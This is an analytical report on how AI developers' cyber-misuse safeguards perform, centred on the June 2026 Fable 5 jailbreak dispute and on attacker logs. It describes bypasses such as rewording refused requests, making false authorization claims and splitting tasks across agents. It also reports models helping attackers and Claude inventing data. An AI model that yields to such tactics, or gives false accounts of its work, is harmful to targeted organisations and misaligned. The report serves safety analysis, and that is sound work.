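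Vetting excludes people who cannot easily prove who they are, and even verified users can lose access. ZURB, a design company, reported that several researchers outside the United States and Europe suddenly lost their Daybreak Blue access. OpenAI called this a technical error and told them to verify again. The report is brief and does not show how common such failures are, but an independent researcher or small firm in the middle of an incident may have no quick way to replace the lost access.

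### What monitoring adds, and its price in privacy

Account monitoring is the layer best suited to catching users who split a harmful task into separate questions. It can also use stronger classifiers than a live filter, because no user is waiting for an answer, but it depends on stored records.

With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' platforms. It said this was partly to counter attacks that span many requests and partly to find and correct false alarms. It promised not to train models on the data, to log every time staff look at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

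Keeping records for 30 days should help catch someone who asks for all the parts of a task within a few days, but it helps less against a slow attacker. When Anthropic described the threat from biological and chemical weapons in 2025, it assumed dozens of queries over weeks or months. If an early question raised no suspicion, the company may have deleted it before the last one arrives. The 30-day period is a compromise, since keeping records longer would improve detection but reduce privacy.

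Much of the burden falls on business customers. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* reports that the new storage rule overrode earlier contracts under which Anthropic stored nothing. A law firm or hospital that had relied on such a contract would have to accept the storage or give up the model. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* adds that data stored for safety monitoring could become visible to governments, since a company can hand over only the records it has kept.

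The rule also applies to all users in order to find the few who misuse the model, so most of the stored conversations belong to people who have done nothing wrong. When a monitor flags one of these people by mistake, human reviewers can correct the error only by reading that person's conversations.

### The release pause of November 2026

Developers can also respond to weak safeguards by holding a model back. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities. Anthropic later delayed releases for a different reason, the quality of its filters.

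On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Anthropic had found that these were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), which quotes the essay, reports a six-week delay for the company's latest model. Amodei said the delay could go on longer if Anthropic was not satisfied with its safety and security progress by January.

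This could happen even if the classifiers had not become worse. If a filter misses the same small share of attacks on two models, the misses do more damage on the more capable one because each successful attacker gets more help. Anthropic could have widened the safety margin again, as it did for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, but that would have blocked more legitimate work. Amodei did not say which measurement fell short, so outsiders cannot tell whether the filters missed too many attacks, blocked too many harmless requests, or both. The decision is more credible than the company's favourable reports about its own safeguards because it delayed products Anthropic wanted to sell.

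## The dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the US government restricted them over a single reported bypass. The delay to its releases in November, by contrast, was one Anthropic chose. Much of the argument after the June withdrawal was about how serious one bypass is, so the dispute is useful for judging the claim that safeguards protect very little.

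### From launch to suspension and back

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday, June 9. A week earlier, an executive order had set up voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government on releasing frontier models, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains. A source close to Anthropic, quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, said the company had told the government several times about the launch and that officials had not objected.

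Within days, a well-known jailbreaker publicly claimed to have got past Fable 5's restrictions. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a bypass and told Anthropic about it. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned their finding on a call with White House officials about another subject. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that he did so the same day. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

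On Friday, June 12, the government called Anthropic at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an export control directive from the Commerce Department. The directive required government approval before any foreign national could use the models, including those inside the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality at such short notice, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users lost access at about 10 p.m., three days after the launch.

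Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had ended without agreement. On June 26, the Commerce Department allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 worldwide on July 1. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the outcome as a fragile truce.

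### The public claim about chemistry

According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the jailbreaker, known as Pliny the Liberator, claimed to have obtained useful information on sensitive subjects, including chemistry and cybersecurity.

Anthropic replied that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models, but had not defeated its classifiers. The company said some of the published answers did not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information that was already public. It also reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content.

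The two sides were partly using different definitions of a jailbreak. Anthropic's spokesperson counted a bypass as a true jailbreak only if it defeated the core safeguards and gave meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. On a broader definition, talking a model out of a refusal is a jailbreak even if the answer is already in textbooks. Pliny could therefore have bypassed Fable 5's refusal training without gaining anything useful.

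Anthropic's statement that some answers came from another model is plausible, because Fable 5 hands flagged requests to Opus 4.8. But the company was judging its own product, partly from records that only it can see, and Pliny's public evidence was mostly screenshots. A better test would have chemists compare the complete answers with textbooks and with answers from a model without safeguards. They could publish their ratings without publishing the answers.

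The claim may also have influenced the government. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* says that reports from both Amazon and another researcher alarmed the administration. But most of the later argument was about Amazon's finding.

### What Amazon's researchers obtained

Fable 5 refused when the Amazon researchers asked it to look for security problems in some code. When they presented the job as ordinary repair work, it identified known flaws and wrote code demonstrating one of them. The researchers bypassed the safeguard by rewording a request, so the finding provides little evidence about whether splitting a harmful task into separate questions would also work.

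Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the flaws in the code were either publicly documented or planted by the researchers. The exercise therefore tested whether the safeguards would react, and did not show that Fable 5 could find unknown flaws.

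Descriptions of the demonstration code differ. Anthropic says it showed how someone could exploit the flaw. Moussouris describes it as scripts for testing repairs, which the researchers produced partly by hand. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, people familiar with Amazon's concerns said these centred on the model's ability to write "proofs of concept", which security teams use to understand and fix flaws. All three descriptions could be accurate, because one way to test a repair is to try to trigger the original flaw, and code that does this can also serve as a demonstration.

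Kahn (2026) pointed out in Fortune that an attacker could use the same output to locate the flaws, since the model had to find them before it could repair them. The ambiguity argument applies here because an attacker and a programmer could both plausibly send the same repair request.

It is also unclear why Amazon ran the test. According to Fortune (2026), Politico quoted an unnamed source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon says only that governments often consult it about security risks and that it does not discuss the details.

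### The government's case

The government had not made the directive public when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* examined it. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, gave the fullest public statement of the government's case on June 13.

Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reports that Sacks said a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from Mythos's unrestricted cyber abilities. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei declined because he did not consider the bypass serious. Sacks argued that a bypass is serious by definition if it lets people operate a cyberweapon.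 He also said the administration had acted reluctantly and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic fixed the problem.

An anonymous official told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that Anthropic had not taken the request seriously enough. Another told Axios that the controls applied only to Anthropic because no other company's models surpassed the standard Mythos had set, so the administration did not consider them a national security threat.

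The government had reason to worry about the capabilities behind Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says that Mythos 5, which shares Fable 5's underlying model, finds and exploits software flaws more effectively than any other model. A gap in Fable 5's safeguards could therefore give users more dangerous help than the same gap in a weaker model's safeguards. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* cites Amodei's 2023 warning that a jailbreak could one day be a matter of "life or death".

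But this argument supports the controls only if the bypass could reach those stronger abilities. Fox Business reported that the bypass gave access to Mythos's full cyber abilities and that five other companies had also found it. Kahn concluded from Moussouris's description that it had not unlocked the most powerful ones, such as linking several flaws into a complete attack without human help. The public evidence doesn't settle the disagreement. Four days after the suspension, Wall Street Journal reporter Amrith Ramkumar told Sy and Hudgins in a PBS interview that officials had released little about what Amazon had found.

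The government also had concerns unrelated to the bypass. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that officials had threatened export controls about two weeks earlier, after learning that an organisation abroad, which the White House said had ties to the Chinese Communist Party, had access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency, which conducts electronic espionage and protects sensitive government systems, was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 was released. These concerns were about whom Anthropic had given access, which no classifier in Fable 5 could have changed.

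News reports disagree about whether the Chinese connection involved the bypass at all. In *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) reported for Semafor that officials suspected a China-linked group of accessing Mythos. Fortune's summary of Semafor's reporting says instead that they suspected the group of using Amazon's jailbreak. That would be much stronger evidence of danger, but the updated Semafor article does not make this claim. Anthropic said that the White House had not mentioned Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak.

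### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic disputed both the government's account of the negotiations and its assessment of the danger. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials had asked it to withdraw the model without giving details, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Sacks's account contradicts this. Part of the conflict may be a misunderstanding, because a company that called the finding minor and kept its model online could appear to be refusing.

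The technical argument rests on Anthropic's tests, in which weaker models matched Fable 5's results. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, were among those that found the same flaws. In its first statement, on June 12, Anthropic said that other public models would find the flaws without a bypass. An attacker who wanted this particular help therefore had no reason to bypass Fable 5's safeguards.

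The tests are better evidence about the output in Amazon's report than about the bypass. Every model Anthropic tried could write the demonstration code, even a small and inexpensive one, so the task was too easy to measure the differences between them. Some of the flaws were publicly documented and may have been in the models' training data. A more informative test would apply the same bypass to code with new flaws that weaker models cannot find. If Fable 5 found them, the bypass would provide uplift, even though the examples in Amazon's report did not.

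Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos and reached only behaviour inside the safety margin. This explanation fits the published facts, but Anthropic had much to lose from a different conclusion. It had recently raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed to sell shares to the public.

The company also objected to the standard it believed the government was applying. It argued that if every developer had to recall a model over a narrow jailbreak, this would "essentially halt all new model deployments". No developer can currently prevent all jailbreaks, and Anthropic had said so at launch. Sacks, however, had asked only for a fix to one bypass, which Anthropic could make in a few weeks. According to press reports that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials later insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass.

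### What outside experts said

Moussouris supported Anthropic on the main technical question. Her review found that the prompts worked because they were defensive requests, which the model was meant to help with. She believed developers could not remove this ability without making their models worse at fixing flaws and checking repairs.

She helped create the first bug bounty programmes at Microsoft and the Pentagon, and she sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls. Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, but she said it was not paying her, according to an article in The Atlantic that Willison (2026) quotes. An unnamed source close to the administration dismissed her as a "radical Democrat", which does not rebut her technical argument.

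Moussouris wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report. But TechSpot reported that Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, had also reviewed the research and agreed with Anthropic. Both thought the government had overreacted.

Stamos organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, and nearly 150 security leaders signed it. The signatories argued that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "are not uniquely good" at it. They wrote that several other models could do what Amazon had described, and that the controls did not cover OpenAI's comparable Daybreak service. They also warned that the restrictions took the best tools away from defenders while Chinese models were improving quickly.

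The letter is better evidence of what security professionals think about restrictions than of what Amazon found. Moussouris said that colleagues who signed it had not yet read the report. The signatories played down the abilities of the underlying model, Mythos 5, while Anthropic considers it exceptional and says the safeguards keep those abilities from Fable 5's users. Even a serious bypass of Fable 5 would add little to what attackers can get elsewhere if the signatories are right, but it could add a great deal if Anthropic is right about Mythos 5. The case would then depend on whether this bypass was serious.

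Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, made a point similar to the signatories'. He told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a less capable Claude model to infect a machine with ransomware during a demonstration. The demonstration suggests that controlling only the newest model leaves attackers with other options, but also that the older model's safeguards were too weak.

Far fewer experts in the coverage defended the government. An unnamed policy specialist in Washington told Fox Business that the administration would naturally be tough on a company that led the discussion of AI safety and then seemed slow to respond to a safety concern. That comment explains the politics of the decision but is not evidence about the bypass. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, told CyberScoop that export restrictions on frontier models might sometimes be justified, but criticised this decision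 for lacking clear rules and consistent standards.

Charlie Bullock, a legal specialist at the research group LawAI, raised a separate objection. He told Herrera and Nolan that the letter relied on powers not designed for publicly available AI systems, and called its legal basis "very shaky". In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department undersecretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision, as S&P Global (2026) reported. He said the law did not require such a review. Without it, the evidence went through one fewer check, though this doesn't show that the decision was wrong.

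### The new classifier and the end of the controls

While the models were offline, the company worked with the government to train the classifier that, by Anthropic's figures, blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, Anthropic says, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, which could already find the flaws described in Amazon's report, so users may still get the same result. The new block makes sense if its purpose is to protect abilities that only Fable 5 has, but it does little to prevent the output that Amazon obtained.

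Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defence. The 99% figure shows that Anthropic could block the known technique, but it is weak evidence of how the classifier handles new variations. She was right that false alarms would increase, though Anthropic did not say by how much. Within about three months, Anthropic allowed vulnerability searches in Fable 5.1, although they were part of what had alarmed officials in June.

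The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, examined the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", but the wording is Anthropic's and its post gives no test results. If this account is accurate, the department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards in place when the department imposed its controls. That would not contradict the decision to impose them, since strong safeguards can still have a narrow gap, but it would make it harder to argue that Fable 5 was poorly protected.

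On June 27, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that several agencies considered Fable 5 safe to release again, but that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency had not yet approved. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the export controls. His statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, referred to a new evaluation of "diversion risks", which in export control means the risk that a product will reach people who should not have it.

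The classifier was only part of the settlement. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them proactively, according to a letter from Lutnick that Reuters saw and DW described. The company separately promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and quick notice of significant jailbreaks. It opened a programme for researchers to report cyber jailbreaks and began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Because these steps came at about the same time, it is unclear from the lifting of the controls whether officials thought the new classifier had solved the problem.

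### What one unpublished report can establish

Amazon has not published its report, so outsiders depend on accounts from people who have read it, most of them parties to the dispute. These people agree that Fable 5 refused a security request and then gave similar help when the researchers reworded it. That is enough to confirm the simplest part of the critics' claim, that rewording could defeat even the strongest safeguards Anthropic had released.

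The case doesn't show how easily rewording works in general. To estimate that, researchers would need to know how many wordings Amazon tried, how many failed, and how long it took to find the one that worked. The case is also a poor sample to generalise from, because it became famous through a phone call between powerful people and the government's response. Other bypasses may have been more dangerous but received less attention.

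The evidence favours Anthropic on the usefulness of the output that Amazon obtained. Anthropic's comparisons with weaker models, the two outside reviewers and the letter's signatories all support its position, though most of the signatories had not read the report. Independent researchers could check this if Amazon released the code it used and Fable 5's answers, without the prompts. The flaws were already public or planted for the test, so releasing this material would probably give attackers little help.

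The government's reaction is not a reliable measure of severity either. Officials were also worried about foreign access to Mythos, which would have given them a reason to act whether or not Amazon's bypass was dangerous. The administration was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic over the Pentagon's use of its models, though Sacks denied that this dispute had played any part.

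## Evidence from real attackers' use of AI models

No public evidence shows that an attacker used the bypass behind Fable 5's suspension. Evidence of real misuse comes from other sources, mainly conversations that attackers left on exposed computers, accounts that developers banned, and break-ins that security companies and governments investigated. In these cases, attackers often got help after very simple bypasses and sometimes used that help to do serious damage. These sources don't show how often safeguards stop an attacker.

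### Logs recovered from attackers' computers

*Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026 by Cisco's threat intelligence group, Talos, gives an unusually direct view of attackers' conversations with AI models. Talos studied prompt logs and related files from computers running coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Talos calls the collection significant but gives sizes only for individual cases. One operator left 64 sessions, and another left two very long ones in which the AI assistant took more than 4,200 actions.

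Talos concluded that safeguards "did not provide much protection", whichever model or application the attackers used. Attackers commonly made false or unverified claims that they owned the systems they were targeting or had permission to test them, and models often accepted these claims. Talos found no sophisticated disguises. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) that he had hoped for more protection, but that models also have to support people who do this work for a living.

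Attackers also split risky work across sessions and files. The clearest example is Hephaestus, a toolkit that divided each operation among more than a dozen AI agents, none of which had the full objective. Its operators broke into several organisations, mostly in Southeast Asia. Talos found little or no sign that this triggered safeguards, which it attributes to safeguards checking each request separately. The files Talos examined came from the attackers' side, so they would show a refusal but not any later monitoring by the developer.

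The logs show that attackers use splitting in real operations, but not that it is their usual method. Talos did not count how often attackers used each method, and an attacker who can get help by making a simple false claim does not need to split the task. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* nevertheless treated splitting as the main finding.

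Some models refused firmly, but the refusals were inconsistent. Some asked for proof of authorisation. One operator was refused help with running an exploit against a live website and with making a page for stealing passwords, but got help with password attacks in other conversations after briefly claiming to own the target. In another case, a model described a bulk email project as close to phishing, then withdrew its objections after one unverified claim about the recipients.

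Refusals also came too late. A novice who seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions asked the model for software to overwhelm websites with traffic. The model eventually refused, and continued to refuse from then on, but it had already supplied the basic tool.

### What the attackers in the logs achieved

According to Talos, attackers' existing skill largely determined what they gained from AI. Novices produced tools that worked to some extent but couldn't improve or fix them without more help. Skilled attackers built effective platforms for break-ins and found a steady supply of previously unknown flaws.

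Some of the attacks failed. One operator's AI-built tool tried about 1.9 million passwords without a successful login. Another operator's assistant tried to take control of a server and eventually recorded that it had failed.

Another attack caused harm despite the operator's limited skills. A French-speaking operator, whom Talos rated as a novice-to-intermediate programmer, used AI to turn public research on a known flaw into an automated system for stealing passwords and access keys. The system had a list of 9,180 targets and collected data from 54. The case is evidence that AI increased what the operator could do, but it doesn't show how any safeguard performed because Talos recovered no conversations.

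### The espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company believes worked for the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

Anthropic estimates from the pace, volume and pattern of requests that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. People chose the targets and decided which stolen data to keep.

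This share of the work does not measure uplift, because the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools that a skilled human team could also have used. The main gain was therefore in speed and saved labour. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, such as passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

The operators got past Claude's training by pretending to work for legitimate security companies. Their software also divided the attack into tasks that each looked acceptable. A well-resourced state group was already relying on the same combination of methods almost a year before Talos published its study.

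Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 because the activity was so sustained. At its peak, the software sent several requests per second, far faster than any person could. Anthropic spent the next ten days tracing the operation and banned accounts as it found them. Monitoring caught the attackers even though they had split up the work, but only after they had stolen data and, the evidence suggests, passed their access to other teams. A slower operation might have taken longer to notice.

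### The 832 banned accounts

A single campaign is weak evidence about ordinary misuse. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations. The researchers chose accounts with enough detail to compare their activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, and recorded 13,873 instances of malicious activity.

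Most attackers used Claude to prepare for attacks. About 67% asked for help developing malware, but only 6.5% used a model to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Guru and colleagues do not estimate what share of the work Claude did, but they report that 80% of the attackers misused Claude Code, which can carry out tasks as well as answer questions.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise, but they also saw more requests for help with working inside networks that attackers had already entered.

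The score adds together the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact, so an account can score highly even if nobody used the malware it produced. This makes sense for deciding which accounts to investigate first, but scores can rise without more damage to victims. Guru and colleagues give no total for harm across the 832 accounts.

### The cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report

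Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, covers seven kinds of harm from misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 (The Next Web, *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, 2026). Anthropic chose the most notable or novel cases and warns that they are not typical. The table summarises four of the cyber operations.

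| Operation | What AI did | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage | Ran much of the phishing, rebuilt malware that security products had detected, and extracted stolen data | More than 20 organisations targeted; over 300,000 national identity records stolen from one |
| Suspected members of the extortion group ShinyHunters | Did nearly all the work in one break-in through a software supplier | Data stolen from about 200 of that supplier's customers; more than a terabyte stolen from another victim |
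| Chinese-speaking group that included two university students | Searched for targets and unknown flaws around the clock | About 50 organisations targeted; students' and citizens' personal data stolen |
| French-speaking political activist | Helped develop a new exploit, managed agents and built a searchable database of stolen personal data | Access gained to at least 14 of 42 targets; an estimated 12–26 gigabytes stolen |

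Anthropic argues that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers", which seems to contradict Talos's finding that skill limited what attackers achieved. Guru and colleagues' results appear to support Anthropic, since technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the risk score (r = 0.28). But that score reflects how worrying the assistance was, while Talos considered whether attackers' tools worked well and whether the attackers could improve them.

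The September cases support the claim that an operation now needs fewer people better than the claim that it needs no skill. One of the two students had interned at a security company, and the activist built a custom scanner to find exposed access keys. Anthropic also says that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. A larger role for AI therefore doesn't necessarily mean more harm, although it lets one person attack many more targets.

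Anthropic gives few details about how it detected the cyber operations but is more specific about some other cases. In one, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application involving research on a dangerous virus, which led investigators to a platform serving dozens of researchers. In another, an outside group's tip exposed a Russian influence operation. A single block or outside report may therefore help investigators detect tasks split across many requests, by giving them a reason to examine a longer history.

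### Reports from OpenAI, Google and Britain's cyber agency

The other major developers also publish accounts of misuse. OpenAI reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including networks behind scams, influence operations and cyberattacks. It found that attackers used AI to speed up old methods and did not gain novel offensive abilities from its models. That finding is more than a year old, and models have become much more capable since.

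OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) also describes Russian-speaking users who sought help with several components of a larger malware tool. The company linked them to criminal groups partly because they had posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel, so more careful criminals would have been harder to identify.

In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that AI was making attackers more productive at researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware. In May, Google reported that it had found an attacker with an exploit for a previously unknown flaw, and that it believed AI had helped develop the exploit. This was the first such case Google had identified. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google may have prevented this by discovering it first.

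Google did not believe the attacker had used its Gemini model, according to a Fortune report quoted in beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. Google could still find the case because it also investigates break-ins and conducts security research. It would probably have missed the case if it had relied only on Gemini's records.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, learns of attacks from the organisations they affect. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen a marked increase in these attacks since September. Attackers were using automated tools built for legitimate security testing, together with cheap open-weight models or model access from illegal resellers. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some incidents caused downtime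 and others gave attackers a foothold inside networks.

The NCSC said that none of the exploited weaknesses were new and that the tools gave attackers no new capability. The tools helped through their speed, persistence and low cost. Sophos' *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) similarly found that AI was making attacks shorter, with limited evidence of entirely new types of attack. The activity the NCSC saw was also easy to detect, though the agency warned that future tools might be stealthier.

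Three weeks before the NCSC announced the rise, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws. Both statements can be true if attackers were using AI in a larger share of attacks without a matching increase in the total number of attacks. The NCSC may also have received more reports in those three weeks.

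### What attackers do after a refusal

After a refusal, attackers often tried again or went elsewhere. In one of Talos's cases, a Spanish-speaking operator spent a long time trying to persuade a model to look for flaws in apps on the messaging service Telegram. When it kept refusing, the operator switched to a model without safeguards. That model did the work quickly, and the operation later stole data on more than 1,300 users from one app.

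Some people prepare for refusals in advance. The developer of the research platform that Anthropic investigated built a system that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, but the operator regained access within days. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work.

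Switching models can still limit the help someone gets. Anthropic found a researcher outside the United States using Claude for work on dangerous bird flu viruses. Its classifiers blocked that kind of work on stronger models, so the exchanges took place on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic says provided mainly clerical help. Anthropic does not claim that the researcher intended harm. The safeguards reduced uplift in this case, unlike that of the Telegram operator, who found a replacement that could do the job.

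Attackers can also avoid account checks by stealing access. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that let software use a model at the owner's expense. A thief's requests appear under a legitimate customer's name, mixed with that customer's normal traffic, which makes monitoring an account's history less effective.

### How the records were selected

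Developers can report only the misuse they detect on their own services. Their reports probably overrepresent attackers who were careless, used the service heavily or resembled attackers the developer already knew. Someone who spread a few inconspicuous requests across several accounts and companies would be much less likely to appear in them.

Talos's logs can include misuse that developers missed, because collecting them did not depend on a developer noticing the attacker. But Axios reports that Talos found the files because attackers had accidentally exposed them online. Careful attackers are probably missing from this collection too. People who gave up after a refusal would leave shorter logs and fewer finished tools than those who kept going, which could make safeguards look less effective than they are.

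Guru and colleagues' data end in March 2026, before Fable 5 existed, so they don't cover its safeguards. Talos mostly identifies the applications that attackers used rather than the exact models, so its study cannot show whether the newest safeguards worked better than older ones.

Neither kind of record gives a success rate per attempt. The available fractions count targets instead. The activist got into at least 14 of 42 targets (33%), while the French-speaking operator in Talos's study collected data from 54 of 9,180 (0.6%). These figures depend on how the attackers chose their targets and how well those targets were defended. To measure the safeguards, researchers would need to count every attempt to get harmful help, including those the model refused and those nobody flagged.

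Developers and outside investigators could compare their records to estimate what share of attackers' accounts the developers detect. If Talos recovered logs from 100 accounts and the developers had already banned 60 of them, that would suggest a detection rate of about 60% for attackers who expose their files. The rate would probably be lower for more careful attackers. They could make this comparison without publishing the conversations.

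### Why the best-protected models are missing from the cases

Anthropic says all but one of its September cases involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which have weaker safeguards against cyber misuse than Fable 5. The exception was a case of illicit distillation, in which a company secretly trains its own model on the answers of another company's model. Anthropic also says it found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models.

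The exception provides some evidence that the safeguards worked. The Chinese developer Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cyber abilities but gave up after the safeguards made its attempts less effective. According to Anthropic, Zhipu employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another company's leading model because they considered those models' safeguards weaker. But distillation requires very many useful answers, so a filter can ruin the effort even if it misses some requests. An attacker who needs only a few answers might have more success.

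Because of the June suspension, Fable 5 was also available to the public for only about 65 days of the roughly nine-month period. Mythos 5 was open only to selected partners. Even if Fable 5 had featured in one in ten serious cyber cases during the period, there would be a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that five cases chosen at random included none of them. Anthropic's broader statement covers more than its published cases, but investigations take time, and the company may not yet have found misuse from the summer.

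Missed detection is harder to rule out. Anthropic's 30-day storage rule should give it a better chance of finding misuse of Fable 5 than of services where it stores nothing. But an attacker could still hide by using stolen keys or splitting requests across unconnected accounts. Anthropic's failure to find misuse is weakest as evidence against attacks like these, which its monitoring is least able to detect.

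Attackers may also have had little reason to use Fable 5. The September operations did serious damage with weaker Claude models, and the NCSC's cases involved familiar weaknesses that cheap models could exploit. Strong safeguards probably make the choice to use other models easier. The Zhipu case supports that explanation, but two months of public access is too short a time to show how well Fable 5's safeguards would work against attackers who specifically need its abilities.

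## What a bypass means for judging a model's cyber risk

Developers and governments test a model with its safeguards removed to estimate what it can do, and with its safeguards in place to estimate what an outsider could get from it. Neither result is enough to judge the risk, because an attacker who bypasses the safeguards gains something only if the model's help is better than what they could already get elsewhere.

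### What the two kinds of test measure

Evaluators measuring what a model can do have to stop it from refusing, because a refusal and an inability both count as failures. GPT-6 Astra would look almost incapable of writing exploits if OpenAI had published only its 2.4% score under ordinary safeguards, and not the 92% that vetted defenders can get. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, it occasionally refused a task, and AISI retried until it attempted the task.

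AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two sets of tests. The first has 70 short tasks that measure separate skills, such as finding flaws or working out how a program functions. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical job and little knowledge of security, while the hardest usually require more than ten years' experience. The second set uses "cyber ranges", simulated networks built by AISI in which a model has to carry out a whole attack without help. One range has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

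Test scores depend on how much computing the evaluators allow. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study that rated models by how long a person would need to do the tasks the models could complete. GPT-5.3 Codex completed 3.1-hour tasks with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5-hour tasks with ten million. A test without safeguards may therefore underestimate what a well-funded attacker could get from the model. It can also overstate the danger to real networks, because the ranges AISI described in July had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

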